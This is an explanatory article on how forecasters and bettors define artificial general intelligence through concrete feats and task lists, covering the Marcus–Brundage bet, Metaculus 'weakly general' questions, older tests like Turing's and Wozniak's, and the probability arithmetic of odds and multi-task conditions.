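# Concrete feats as tests of artificial general intelligence in forecasts and bets

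## What a resolution criterion is and why AGI needs one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers disagree about what that means, and at least as much about when it will arrive. Forecasters publish probabilities for it and some people bet money on it, so someone must eventually decide whether it has happened. One way to make that decision easier is to name a feat, a single achievement that would be outstanding for a human professional, such as winning a journalism prize under a pen name or discovering a new cancer treatment.

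Both conditions are harder to judge than they sound. For the prize, the judge would have to know which prizes count, since a Pulitzer and a regional press club's award are different achievements. While the author behind the pen name stays secret, nobody outside knows that an AI won. Once the AI is revealed, the jury may take the prize back, so the judge needs a rule for withdrawn prizes. The judge would also have to decide how much human help is allowed, since a person may have picked the story, phoned the sources and thrown away many bad drafts.

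Whether the cancer condition is met depends on what "discover" means. A program could propose a molecule, which chemists then make and doctors test on patients for years. The discovery might be the proposal, the first trial in which patients live longer, or the regulator's approval. An old drug that turns out to work against a different tumour may or may not count as "new". "An AI" could be one system, or a dozen specialised programs with laboratory staff working between them.

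### Questions, criteria and evidence

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. The written condition that decides the answer is called the resolution criterion, and a question "resolves" when a judge applies it. A typical example is Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), about a contest in which AI systems solve puzzles made of coloured grids. The site set a closing date of November 3, 2025, and said it would take the answer from a named column of the contest's leaderboard.

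Such detail can prevent disputes. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on a newer version of those puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, with the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If two people had bet on "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the software, each could reasonably have claimed to have won.

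Vague abilities need an operational definition, which replaces the concept with something people can observe or measure. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* does this for housework. It requires a robot to wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking any and in less than 120% of the average human time. The robot must also do this "reliably", but the bet doesn't specify how many plates it must handle to meet that standard.

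Even a measurable condition can fail to test what its author wanted to find out. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a test of AGI could be whether an AI can start a technology company and grow it until it is worth $1 billion. Huang thought that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that Huang qualified his answer by pointing out that Fridman had said a billion and "you didn't say forever". A company worth $1 billion for one afternoon would meet Fridman's condition as worded, but that hardly seems to be what he had in mind. Huang said on the same podcast that 100,000 of today's AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

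How far a criterion's wording can diverge from its intent depends on how the condition is logically related to AGI. A necessary condition is one that every AGI would meet, so failure rules AGI out. A sufficient condition is one that only an AGI could meet, so success proves that AGI exists. Many conditions are neither, so the result is only evidence, which may change the probability of AGI a little or a lot. The journalism prize seems to be in this group, because an AGI's owners might never enter it for a prize, and a system that was excellent with documents and prose but very poor at everything else might win one. The cancer treatment also has a timing problem, because an AGI could exist for years while the trials ran.

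### What odds imply

A bet attaches a number to the criterion. Suppose that Ann risks $4 to win $1 that an AI will have won a journalism prize by the end of 2030. Let p be her probability that the judge will rule yes. She gains 1 with probability p and loses 4 with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is zero at p = 0.8. Above 80% the bet is worth taking, and below 80% she should leave it alone. In general, someone who risks a to win b breaks even at a/(a + b). The person on the other side of Ann's bet risks 1 to win 4, and needs only a 20% chance of "no".

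Odds are only a rough guide to belief. If Ann takes the bet, her probability is probably 80% or more, but she may also want publicity or enjoy betting. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus describes his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, at $20,000 against $2,000. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever won, so the break-even probability of 91% is weak evidence of what either believes.

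There is a bigger catch, which is that the 80% is a probability for the criterion and may be a poor one for AGI. Write C for "the judge rules that the condition was met by the deadline" and A for "AGI existed by the deadline". Then

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

If the judge makes no mistakes, P(C | A) is 1 when the condition is necessary for AGI, and P(C | not A) is 0 when it is sufficient. The price of the bet equals the probability of AGI only when both hold.

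A hypothetical bet shows how much can go wrong otherwise. Ann thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and she bets that an AI system will win a certain prize by then. She thinks an AGI would have won it with probability 0.5, and that without AGI, a lesser system with human help would have won it with probability 0.4. Her probability for the prize is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.43, well above her probability for AGI. If the prize is won, the bet pays in full, but her probability for AGI rises only to 0.15/0.43, or about 35%.

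### Why the usual definitions do not resolve

Two people with money at stake can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. It would be simpler to ask "Will AGI exist by 2030?" and let the judge look up the definition than to write a specific criterion, but the definitions in circulation do not help much to settle such a disagreement. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a friend of its writer who thought even a definition was unnecessary. "We'll know AGI when we see it," he said, and compared it to a court case about obscenity. That standard may do for private conversation, but not for a bet.

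The best-known definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A judge would have to interpret nearly every word. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system that did all office work but no plumbing might pass by one measure and fail by another. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. "Outperform" could refer to results in a trial or in an actual job. If "systems" can mean many separate programs, none of them has to be general.

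OpenAI has also defined AGI in terms of profit. Kahn cites reporting by The Information that the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Financial accounts could almost settle whether that criterion had been met, but "could generate" is open to interpretation, and a company might earn that much from something that nobody would consider generally intelligent. OpenAI's more recent statements are less precise. The charter mentions AGI twelve times and defines it once, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions it twice and does not define it.

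*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. This alone would leave a judge to choose the adult, but the paper also provides a way to score an AI, which leaves the judge much less to decide. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. An AI that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

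This is much closer to a resolution criterion than the sentence it grew from, but a bet would also have to name the tester and the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two honest testers could report different totals. The standard can also vary. Researchers at Google DeepMind published their own list of ten faculties in March 2026, and Kahn reports that their standard is the median of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could meet that standard and still fall short of the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

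Other people define AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can do. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term, similarly describes an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things, and which people. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, so nobody can work out what share of them a system can do. The word "virtually" also allows for exceptions, so an enthusiast can dismiss any single failure that a sceptic finds. In 2023 a DeepMind team proposed a scale of levels that runs up to "Superhuman", but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that the team did not specify the tasks, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

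The confusion also affects public claims about AGI. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, TechSpot noted, and he made it on different grounds from the first. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

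Forecasts vary in the same way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compare two median forecasts from one large survey of AI experts. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Even within a single definition, wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. A bet could settle the remaining disagreement if the two sides could first agree on the wording.

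### The older tests

Concrete tests are older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. This operational definition is rather careful because it includes a human baseline.

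In later, simplified versions of the imitation game, a machine only has to pass for a person in typed conversation, so the result depends heavily on how long the judges talk and how hard they try. Eliza, a chatbot from the mid-1960s, convinced some people that it understood them, largely by answering them with questions. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, passed a live competition in 2014. Kahn says neither had much ability beyond the chat, so passing the simplified game is plainly not sufficient for general intelligence. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics also found the test too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world.

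Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an employment test, which machines pass by doing the paid jobs that people do rather than by holding a conversation. His sample of jobs, given in a set of lecture slides, includes receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner, so software alone would fail. The test has the same problem as the word "most", because somebody has to say how many jobs are enough.

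In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee there, and others turned his remark into the coffee test. Foresight Institute's *AI* explains that the test appeals because a simple description sums up the complexity and adaptability the job demands. Kitchens differ, so the robot has to find what it needs in each one. But a robot could be good only in kitchens, and an AGI might have no body. A reader of Marcus raised the second objection to a similar condition, that an AI should be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The reader argued that if AGI came before sufficiently dexterous robots, Marcus could win a bet against AGI in a world that already had it.

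Ben Goertzel, who helped to bring the term AGI into use, proposed in 2012 that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as human students and get its degree. He offered this as a sufficient condition for saying that AGI existed. It is a poor necessary condition, because many intelligent people have no degree. A judge could easily verify the degree, but would find it harder to decide whether the robot had taken classes in the same way as human students. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that the robot student test is harder than the coffee test, and ranks Nilsson's jobs test above both. More recently, Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that AGI has become a term of hype and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" built around work.

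Present-day forecasters and bettors have developed these ideas in four ways. Some hold that a feat worthy of a major prize is enough to show general intelligence. Others want one unified system to pass a fixed set of ordinary tasks, as in the AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. A third group would identify AGI by its effects on employment and output. A fourth would stop forecasting AGI and ask about particular abilities and events instead.

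## The view that a prize-level feat shows general intelligence

The main argument for using feats as a criterion is that an achievement at the top of a profession draws on many abilities at once, so an AI that managed one by itself would probably have much of what people mean by general intelligence. To win a major prize for investigative journalism, for example, a reporter has to notice a story, find documents, work out which of them to trust, get reluctant people to talk and write something that strangers want to finish, and being very good at only one of these is not enough. A feat is also a single event, so a judge would have only one thing to check.

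Prize-level feats also have practical advantages as tests. A prize jury usually has no stake in anyone's forecast, and it compares the work with the best that people produced that year, so bettors don't have to define their own standard of quality. The award is public and has a date. A developer would also struggle to train directly for a prize, because nobody can say in advance what next year's best book will contain, whereas an exam has past papers and a marking scheme.

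A feat is better evidence still if somebody named it before an AI achieved it. Otherwise a company could try its system on a thousand famous problems and announce only the few it solved, which might be the ones that suit machines. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought it had been reasonable to suspect selective picking until then, but that it no longer was, because for three decades people had named this problem as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

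Naming a feat also makes it harder to change the standard afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AIs solved major mathematical problems. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each feat once it happens and say they will take notice at the next one. A written condition with a deadline would hold them to the feat they first named. But Aaronson and Yudkowsky both had warning signs in mind. A warning sign can be useful even if it sometimes appears without AGI, whereas proof of AGI requires a feat that only AGI could achieve.

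A few people have held this view. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) as competently as he could, and called this an objective way to say "codes like Taelin". An algorithm that met this definition might still have been unable to follow the plot of a film. The review *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as false.

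### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist and the head of Sony's computer science laboratories, set a much harder goal in 2016. His Nobel Turing Challenge is to build an AI that does science largely on its own and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with a target date of 2050 in later versions. The system would have to choose questions, form hypotheses and test them, which in biology also means running laboratory equipment.

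The "Turing" in the name refers to the further question of whether the machine's work could pass as that of a top human scientist. An AI could succeed at the science without passing as human, for example by testing millions of hypotheses that no person would have bothered with. It could also pass as a competent scientist for years and discover nothing important. Winning a journalism prize under a pen name would likewise require both excellent work and a jury that takes the author for a person. For a bet on AGI, only the excellence seems essential, since the disguise mainly prevents the jury from being prejudiced for or against machines.

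### From the offers to Musk to the bet with Brundage

The best-known bet on feats began as an offer that Elon Musk ignored. In 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, offered to bet him $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things: understand films, understand novels, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus adapted these conditions from a text that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus. If AI managed only one or two, he wrote, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part".

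Other people joined in, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus were offering Musk five times the original stake (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, 2022). Musk had not replied. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

By then Marcus had made a second offer. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the sum to $10 million, as Marcus told Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't accept that offer in the following days either. A few days later, in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus explained why he liked his side of the bet. He read Musk as claiming that AI would do any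 intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would be enough to beat him. Marcus listed eleven things that ordinary people do, many of them physical, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike, and three that the most skilled people manage at least occasionally: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

On December 30, 2024, Marcus finally made a bet, with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years. They took four tasks from the 2022 offer and six from the 2024 list. They left out physical tasks, partly so the result would not depend on progress in hardware and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The levels in the table follow Marcus's description of the tasks.

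| | Task | Level | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Ordinary adult | 2022, expanded in 2024 |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| 3 | Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
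| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | 2024 |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries | Expert | 2022 |
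| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Best humans | 2024 |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | 2024 |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best humans | 2024 |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | 2022 |

The bet adds "with little or no human involvement" to the 2024 list's wording of tasks 7, 8 and 9. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that eight would be strong evidence that the "general" part of AGI had arrived.

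### The fine print

Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the rules allow some tailoring to each task because, the bettors argue, nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. The rules limit tailoring mostly by cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work per task. For all ten tasks, that is $10 million and about two years of one person's work, so a well-funded laboratory could adapt its system quite heavily and stay within the rules. Marcus was stricter with Musk, demanding a single system.

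A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, has broad discretion. The judges may consult whomever they like, take months to decide and rule on how general the successful systems are. They may also credit a task that no AI has performed, because the bettors wanted to know what was technically feasible and did not want Brundage to lose a point if, for example, nobody had built a system to write obituaries because it seemed unprofitable.

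That is fair to Brundage, but it gives up much of what made feats attractive as tests. A "Pulitzer-caliber" book doesn't have to go before a Pulitzer jury, so the panel must set the standard of quality itself. A feat that only has to be feasible also has no date or public event to check. Requiring an actual prize would keep those advantages, but the outcome would then depend on whether anyone entered the AI's work.

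The bettors have amended two tasks. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10 and discussed them with Davis, the bettors narrowed it to proofs that rely only on theorems and definitions already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or within N pages of further reading from them, with N to be announced. The AI must convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. That is a severe standard, because a system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing.

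Most of the other tasks have no such numbers. Readers of Marcus and Brundage noticed that one good legal brief might be a fluke, and that the bet did not say how often an AI must repeat a success. Another reader pointed out that 10,000 lines can hold hundreds of times as much logic in one programming language as in another. When a reader asked about films whose meaning is disputed even by people who have seen them many times, one of the bettors replied that the judges had discretion, and that a great answer would be "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side.

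Several readers also thought that the prize-level tasks were the wrong test for AGI, since hardly any humans could pass them and an ordinary AGI could fail them too. Another reader suggested that a specialised program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and had just earned its makers a Nobel Prize, might satisfy the discovery task without being general. If both objections are right, passing task 9 is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. The bettors in effect respond to this by including nine other tasks.

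One reader objected that companies profit when their AI beats the latest intelligence test, whereas nobody profits from training a person to beat one. Companies may therefore train their AI for any feat that becomes famous enough, even one that is hard to train for today.

### What the stakes imply

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance that AI will succeed to break even, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance that it will fall short. Someone nearly certain of winning and someone who thought he would probably lose could both accept Marcus's side, so the odds are very weak evidence of how confident he is. In a note, the bettors told readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

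The pledge to donate affects whether the odds reveal Brundage's beliefs. Both stakes go to charity whoever wins, so the result costs neither man money and only decides who directs $22,000 of donations.

Suppose that both would have given the same sums to charity anyway, and that Brundage values a dollar given to Marcus's charity as much as v dollars given to his own. If he wins, Marcus's $2,000 goes to Brundage's charity, and he gains 2,000(1 − v). If he loses, his own $20,000 goes to Marcus's charity, and he loses 20,000(1 − v). The factor (1 − v) cancels, so the break-even probability is still 91%. But if he likes Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own, with v = 0.9, he is in effect risking $2,000 to win $200. A small wish for publicity could then outweigh the expected loss from a large error in his forecast.

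If Brundage would otherwise have kept the money, the 91% is meaningless, because he pays $20,000 whatever happens and can't profit, however likely he thinks he is to win. He would need another reason to bet. The stated purpose was to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, and the bet has probably done that.

Other forecasters disagreed strongly with those odds. The Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* has shown 83% for Marcus and 17% for Brundage, from 54 forecasters. With a 17% chance of winning, Brundage would lose an average of $16,260 in an ordinary bet on these terms.

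### Any, all and most

The gap between 17% and 91% looks enormous, but a much smaller disagreement about the individual tasks could produce it. If an AI has the same probability p of being able to do each of n tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it can do at least k of them is the sum, for i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. With ten tasks at 80% each, the probability of exactly eight successes is 30%, of nine 27% and of ten 11%. Together that makes 68%. The same 80% gives very different answers under other conditions:

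| Condition | 20% per task | 50% per task | 80% per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 10 | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 (the 2022 offer) | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| 8 of 10 (the Brundage bet) | under 0.01% | 5% | 68% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.2% | 6% | 41% |
| 10 of 10 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 11% |

A sceptic takes a large risk by betting against "any one of" a list of feats. If ten feats each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 89%, and adding another feat only makes the condition easier to meet. Requiring "all of" them makes the bet risky for an optimist instead, which is why Marcus was happy to bet against Musk's claim about every kind of intellectual work. When a bet requires some but not all of the tasks, a small change in the probability of each matters a great deal. Someone who gives each of the ten tasks a 60% chance should give Brundage a 17% chance of winning, the same as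 the Metaculus forecasters. For Brundage to break even, the chance per task has to be about 89%.

In reality the tasks are not independent. An AI that understands novels can probably understand films, and faster AI progress would help with all the tasks. In the extreme case, the tasks all succeed or fail together, and every condition in the last column has a probability of 80%. Correlation therefore raises the chance of meeting a strict condition and lowers the chance of meeting a lenient one.

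The tasks are not equally hard either. AI can miss only two, so it must succeed at at least one of the three prize-level tasks. As AI completes the easier tasks, the Brundage bet therefore becomes a bet on whether it can achieve any one of those three feats, rather than on broad ability. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI can do the other seven tasks, and has an independent 10% chance at each of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Brundage then wins with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If AI can do only six of the easier tasks, it needs two of the three prize-level ones, and his chance falls to about 3%.

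### The tasks since the bet

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted this as correct and wrote that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". The score could range from zero to four, depending on the standard used for each task.

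The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most obvious candidate so far for task 9. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He did not score it against the bet, but his objections match the wording of the task fairly closely. Alpöge had guided the AI for months, which is hard to describe as little or no human involvement. Marcus also had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof, so he would presumably not call it paradigm-shifting.

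The result also bears on task 10, because the proof was written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It shows that an AI with expert guidance can produce formal mathematics on a huge scale, but the task is to translate other people's papers and to succeed 20 times out of 20. Litt, who had questioned that task, has since lost a bet of his own. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he conceded in 2026 that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

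The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis has not settled how much credit the AI deserves. The institute promised $1 million more than 25 years ago, and the Israeli newspaper Globes reported on December 2, 2026, that the institute was struggling to decide whether to pay a mathematician who had used Claude. The institute's president said the rules dated from before the age of AI.

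## The view that one system must pass a fixed set of ordinary tasks

Several readers objected to the prize-level tasks in the Brundage bet because hardly any humans could pass them, yet humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. Some forecasters conclude that the tasks should be ordinary, and that an AI should show its generality by doing many different ones.

Definitions that sound modest can also require more than any one person can do. One person can prove deep theorems and another can compose a symphony, so an AI that could do "anything a human can do on a computer" would surpass every individual who has ever lived. Supporters of the ordinary standard would call such a system superintelligent and keep "AGI" for one that can do what a typical adult can.

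Critics reply that people have read for years about AGI as something that could transform or endanger the world, and that a small minority of people do most transforming work, so an AI at the level of a typical adult might be the wrong thing to forecast. This seems to be mostly a dispute about which event should be called AGI, and a forecaster could ask about both. Tasks that ordinary people can't do but could easily learn are a harder problem. Many people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but an AI that couldn't learn them would be a poor AGI. One suggestion is to compare the AI with a median person after a month of training in each task, but somebody would have to find and train those people.

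The case for testing breadth directly comes from experience with language models. Some could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but still cited papers that did not exist. Before such models, it was reasonable to assume that a program good at university mathematics could also do simpler things. A judge can no longer assume this and has to test the easy tasks separately.

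### The "weakly general" question

The best-known test of this kind is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people have answered. It requires a single system to complete four tasks, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) describes as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. This was an annual chatbot contest. Its organisers reserved the silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and they never awarded it.

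The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can't resolve from grammar alone, without knowing something about the things described. In "The jug would not fit on the shelf because it was too tall", "it" refers to the jug, but if "tall" is changed to "low", "it" refers to the shelf.

For mathematics, the system has to reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. It may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams but can contain any amount of other mathematics. About three-quarters of students who take the exam score below that percentile, so "easily completable" somewhat overstates what the typical graduate can do.

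The last task is to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, using the screen image and the standard controls. The system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player must make many correct moves in a row before the score changes.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while playing a game. The stated purpose is to exclude a set of specialised sub-systems cobbled together. A system could meet these examples without being unified, since a chatbot connected to a separate game-playing program could also report on the game.

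The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria, so a company's statement could be enough without a demonstration. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date the system was first publicly described, so a vote in 2028 could set the answer to a date in 2026.

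### How much of it AI has done

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tasks as done, with only the Atari game left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Mollick's count fairly summarizes what AI can do, but it wouldn't resolve the question, because he credited three different models and the question requires a single system. A current model could presumably do all three tasks, but someone would have to show that the same system can also play the game. The SAT result has another problem. Old papers and worked solutions are all over the internet, so a model trained on much of it has very probably seen more than ten of them. A judge could hardly check, because developers rarely publish their training data.

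The Montezuma's Revenge task may remain undone partly because hardly anyone has a reason to do it. There is no commercial demand for an AI that can explore 24 rooms of a game from the 1980s.

### Criteria that wear out

The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was still open in September 2021, and the median answer from its five forecasters was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and resolved it as "Ambiguous". A more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters. Their forecast stood at 60% when the question closed, and it then awaited resolution.

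The weak question can still be resolved now that the contest has ended, because it requires only a test "of the type" that would have won the medal. But the organisers used to set the length of the conversations and choose the judges, and now the three-person panel would have to do both.

The SAT task is becoming less useful as a test in a different way. The exam board has replaced the paper exam of 2015–2020 with a digital one, while copies of the old papers continue to spread online. Each year it gets harder to train a capable model on fewer than ten of them, so the condition becomes harder to meet for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

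### The stronger question

Metaculus has a companion question about the first "general", rather than "weakly general", AI system. Its conditions appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the play-money betting site Manifold. The tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", so the principle that a typical person should pass no longer applies.

The Turing test lasts two hours, and the participants can send images and audio as well as text. It is "adversarial", meaning the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. The text doesn't specify how many judges the AI must fool, but a later question on the same site requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

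Ordinary chatbots would probably fail a test like this however intelligent they were. A judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and identify the chatbot by its polite refusal. Someone would have to build a system specially for the test, and a company that had AGI might not bother.

The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt. Finally, it must answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a dataset covering 57 subjects. In the Manifold copy, it needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.

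The original question no longer includes the 75% minimum. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows the page as of February 26, 2026, when only the 90% average remained. The condition is now a considerably weaker test of breadth. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects could score 34% in the last one and still average 90%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The Manifold copy is supposed to resolve by "the same criteria" as the original, which could now mean either version.

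Leading language models exceeded an average of 90% on MMLU in 2024. Developers have mostly moved on from APPS to newer coding tests, so a current model may well be above the APPS threshold without a published score. Nobody seems to have tried the model car task, or the two-hour Turing test in the required form.

Robotics researchers have tested some of the abilities needed for the model car task. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put several language models in control of a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and various simulated bodies to test whether a model could perceive a scene, understand the robot's state and act reliably. Assembling a detailed model car would require doing all of this for hours with small parts.

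### Why the forecast moved away

In 2023 the median forecast for the weak question was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median then began to move later, although the models were improving quickly. The middle half in the table runs from the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would pass to the date by which they gave a 75% chance.

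| When | Weak question, median | Middle half | Strong question, median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | February 7, 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 | | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 16, 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 | | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| By June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
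| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The passing of time can explain much of the delay. In mid-2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by November 20, 2025, and it didn't. Someone who had learned nothing else should have ruled out those dates and split the remaining 75% in half. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of

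0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625.

That is halfway, in probability, between the old median, in February 2027, and the 75th percentile, in December 2029. The midpoint between those dates is July 2028, but the true point is probably somewhat earlier, because forecasters usually put more probability on a near month than on a distant one. Even so, the median could have moved later by a year or more without any disappointing news about AI.

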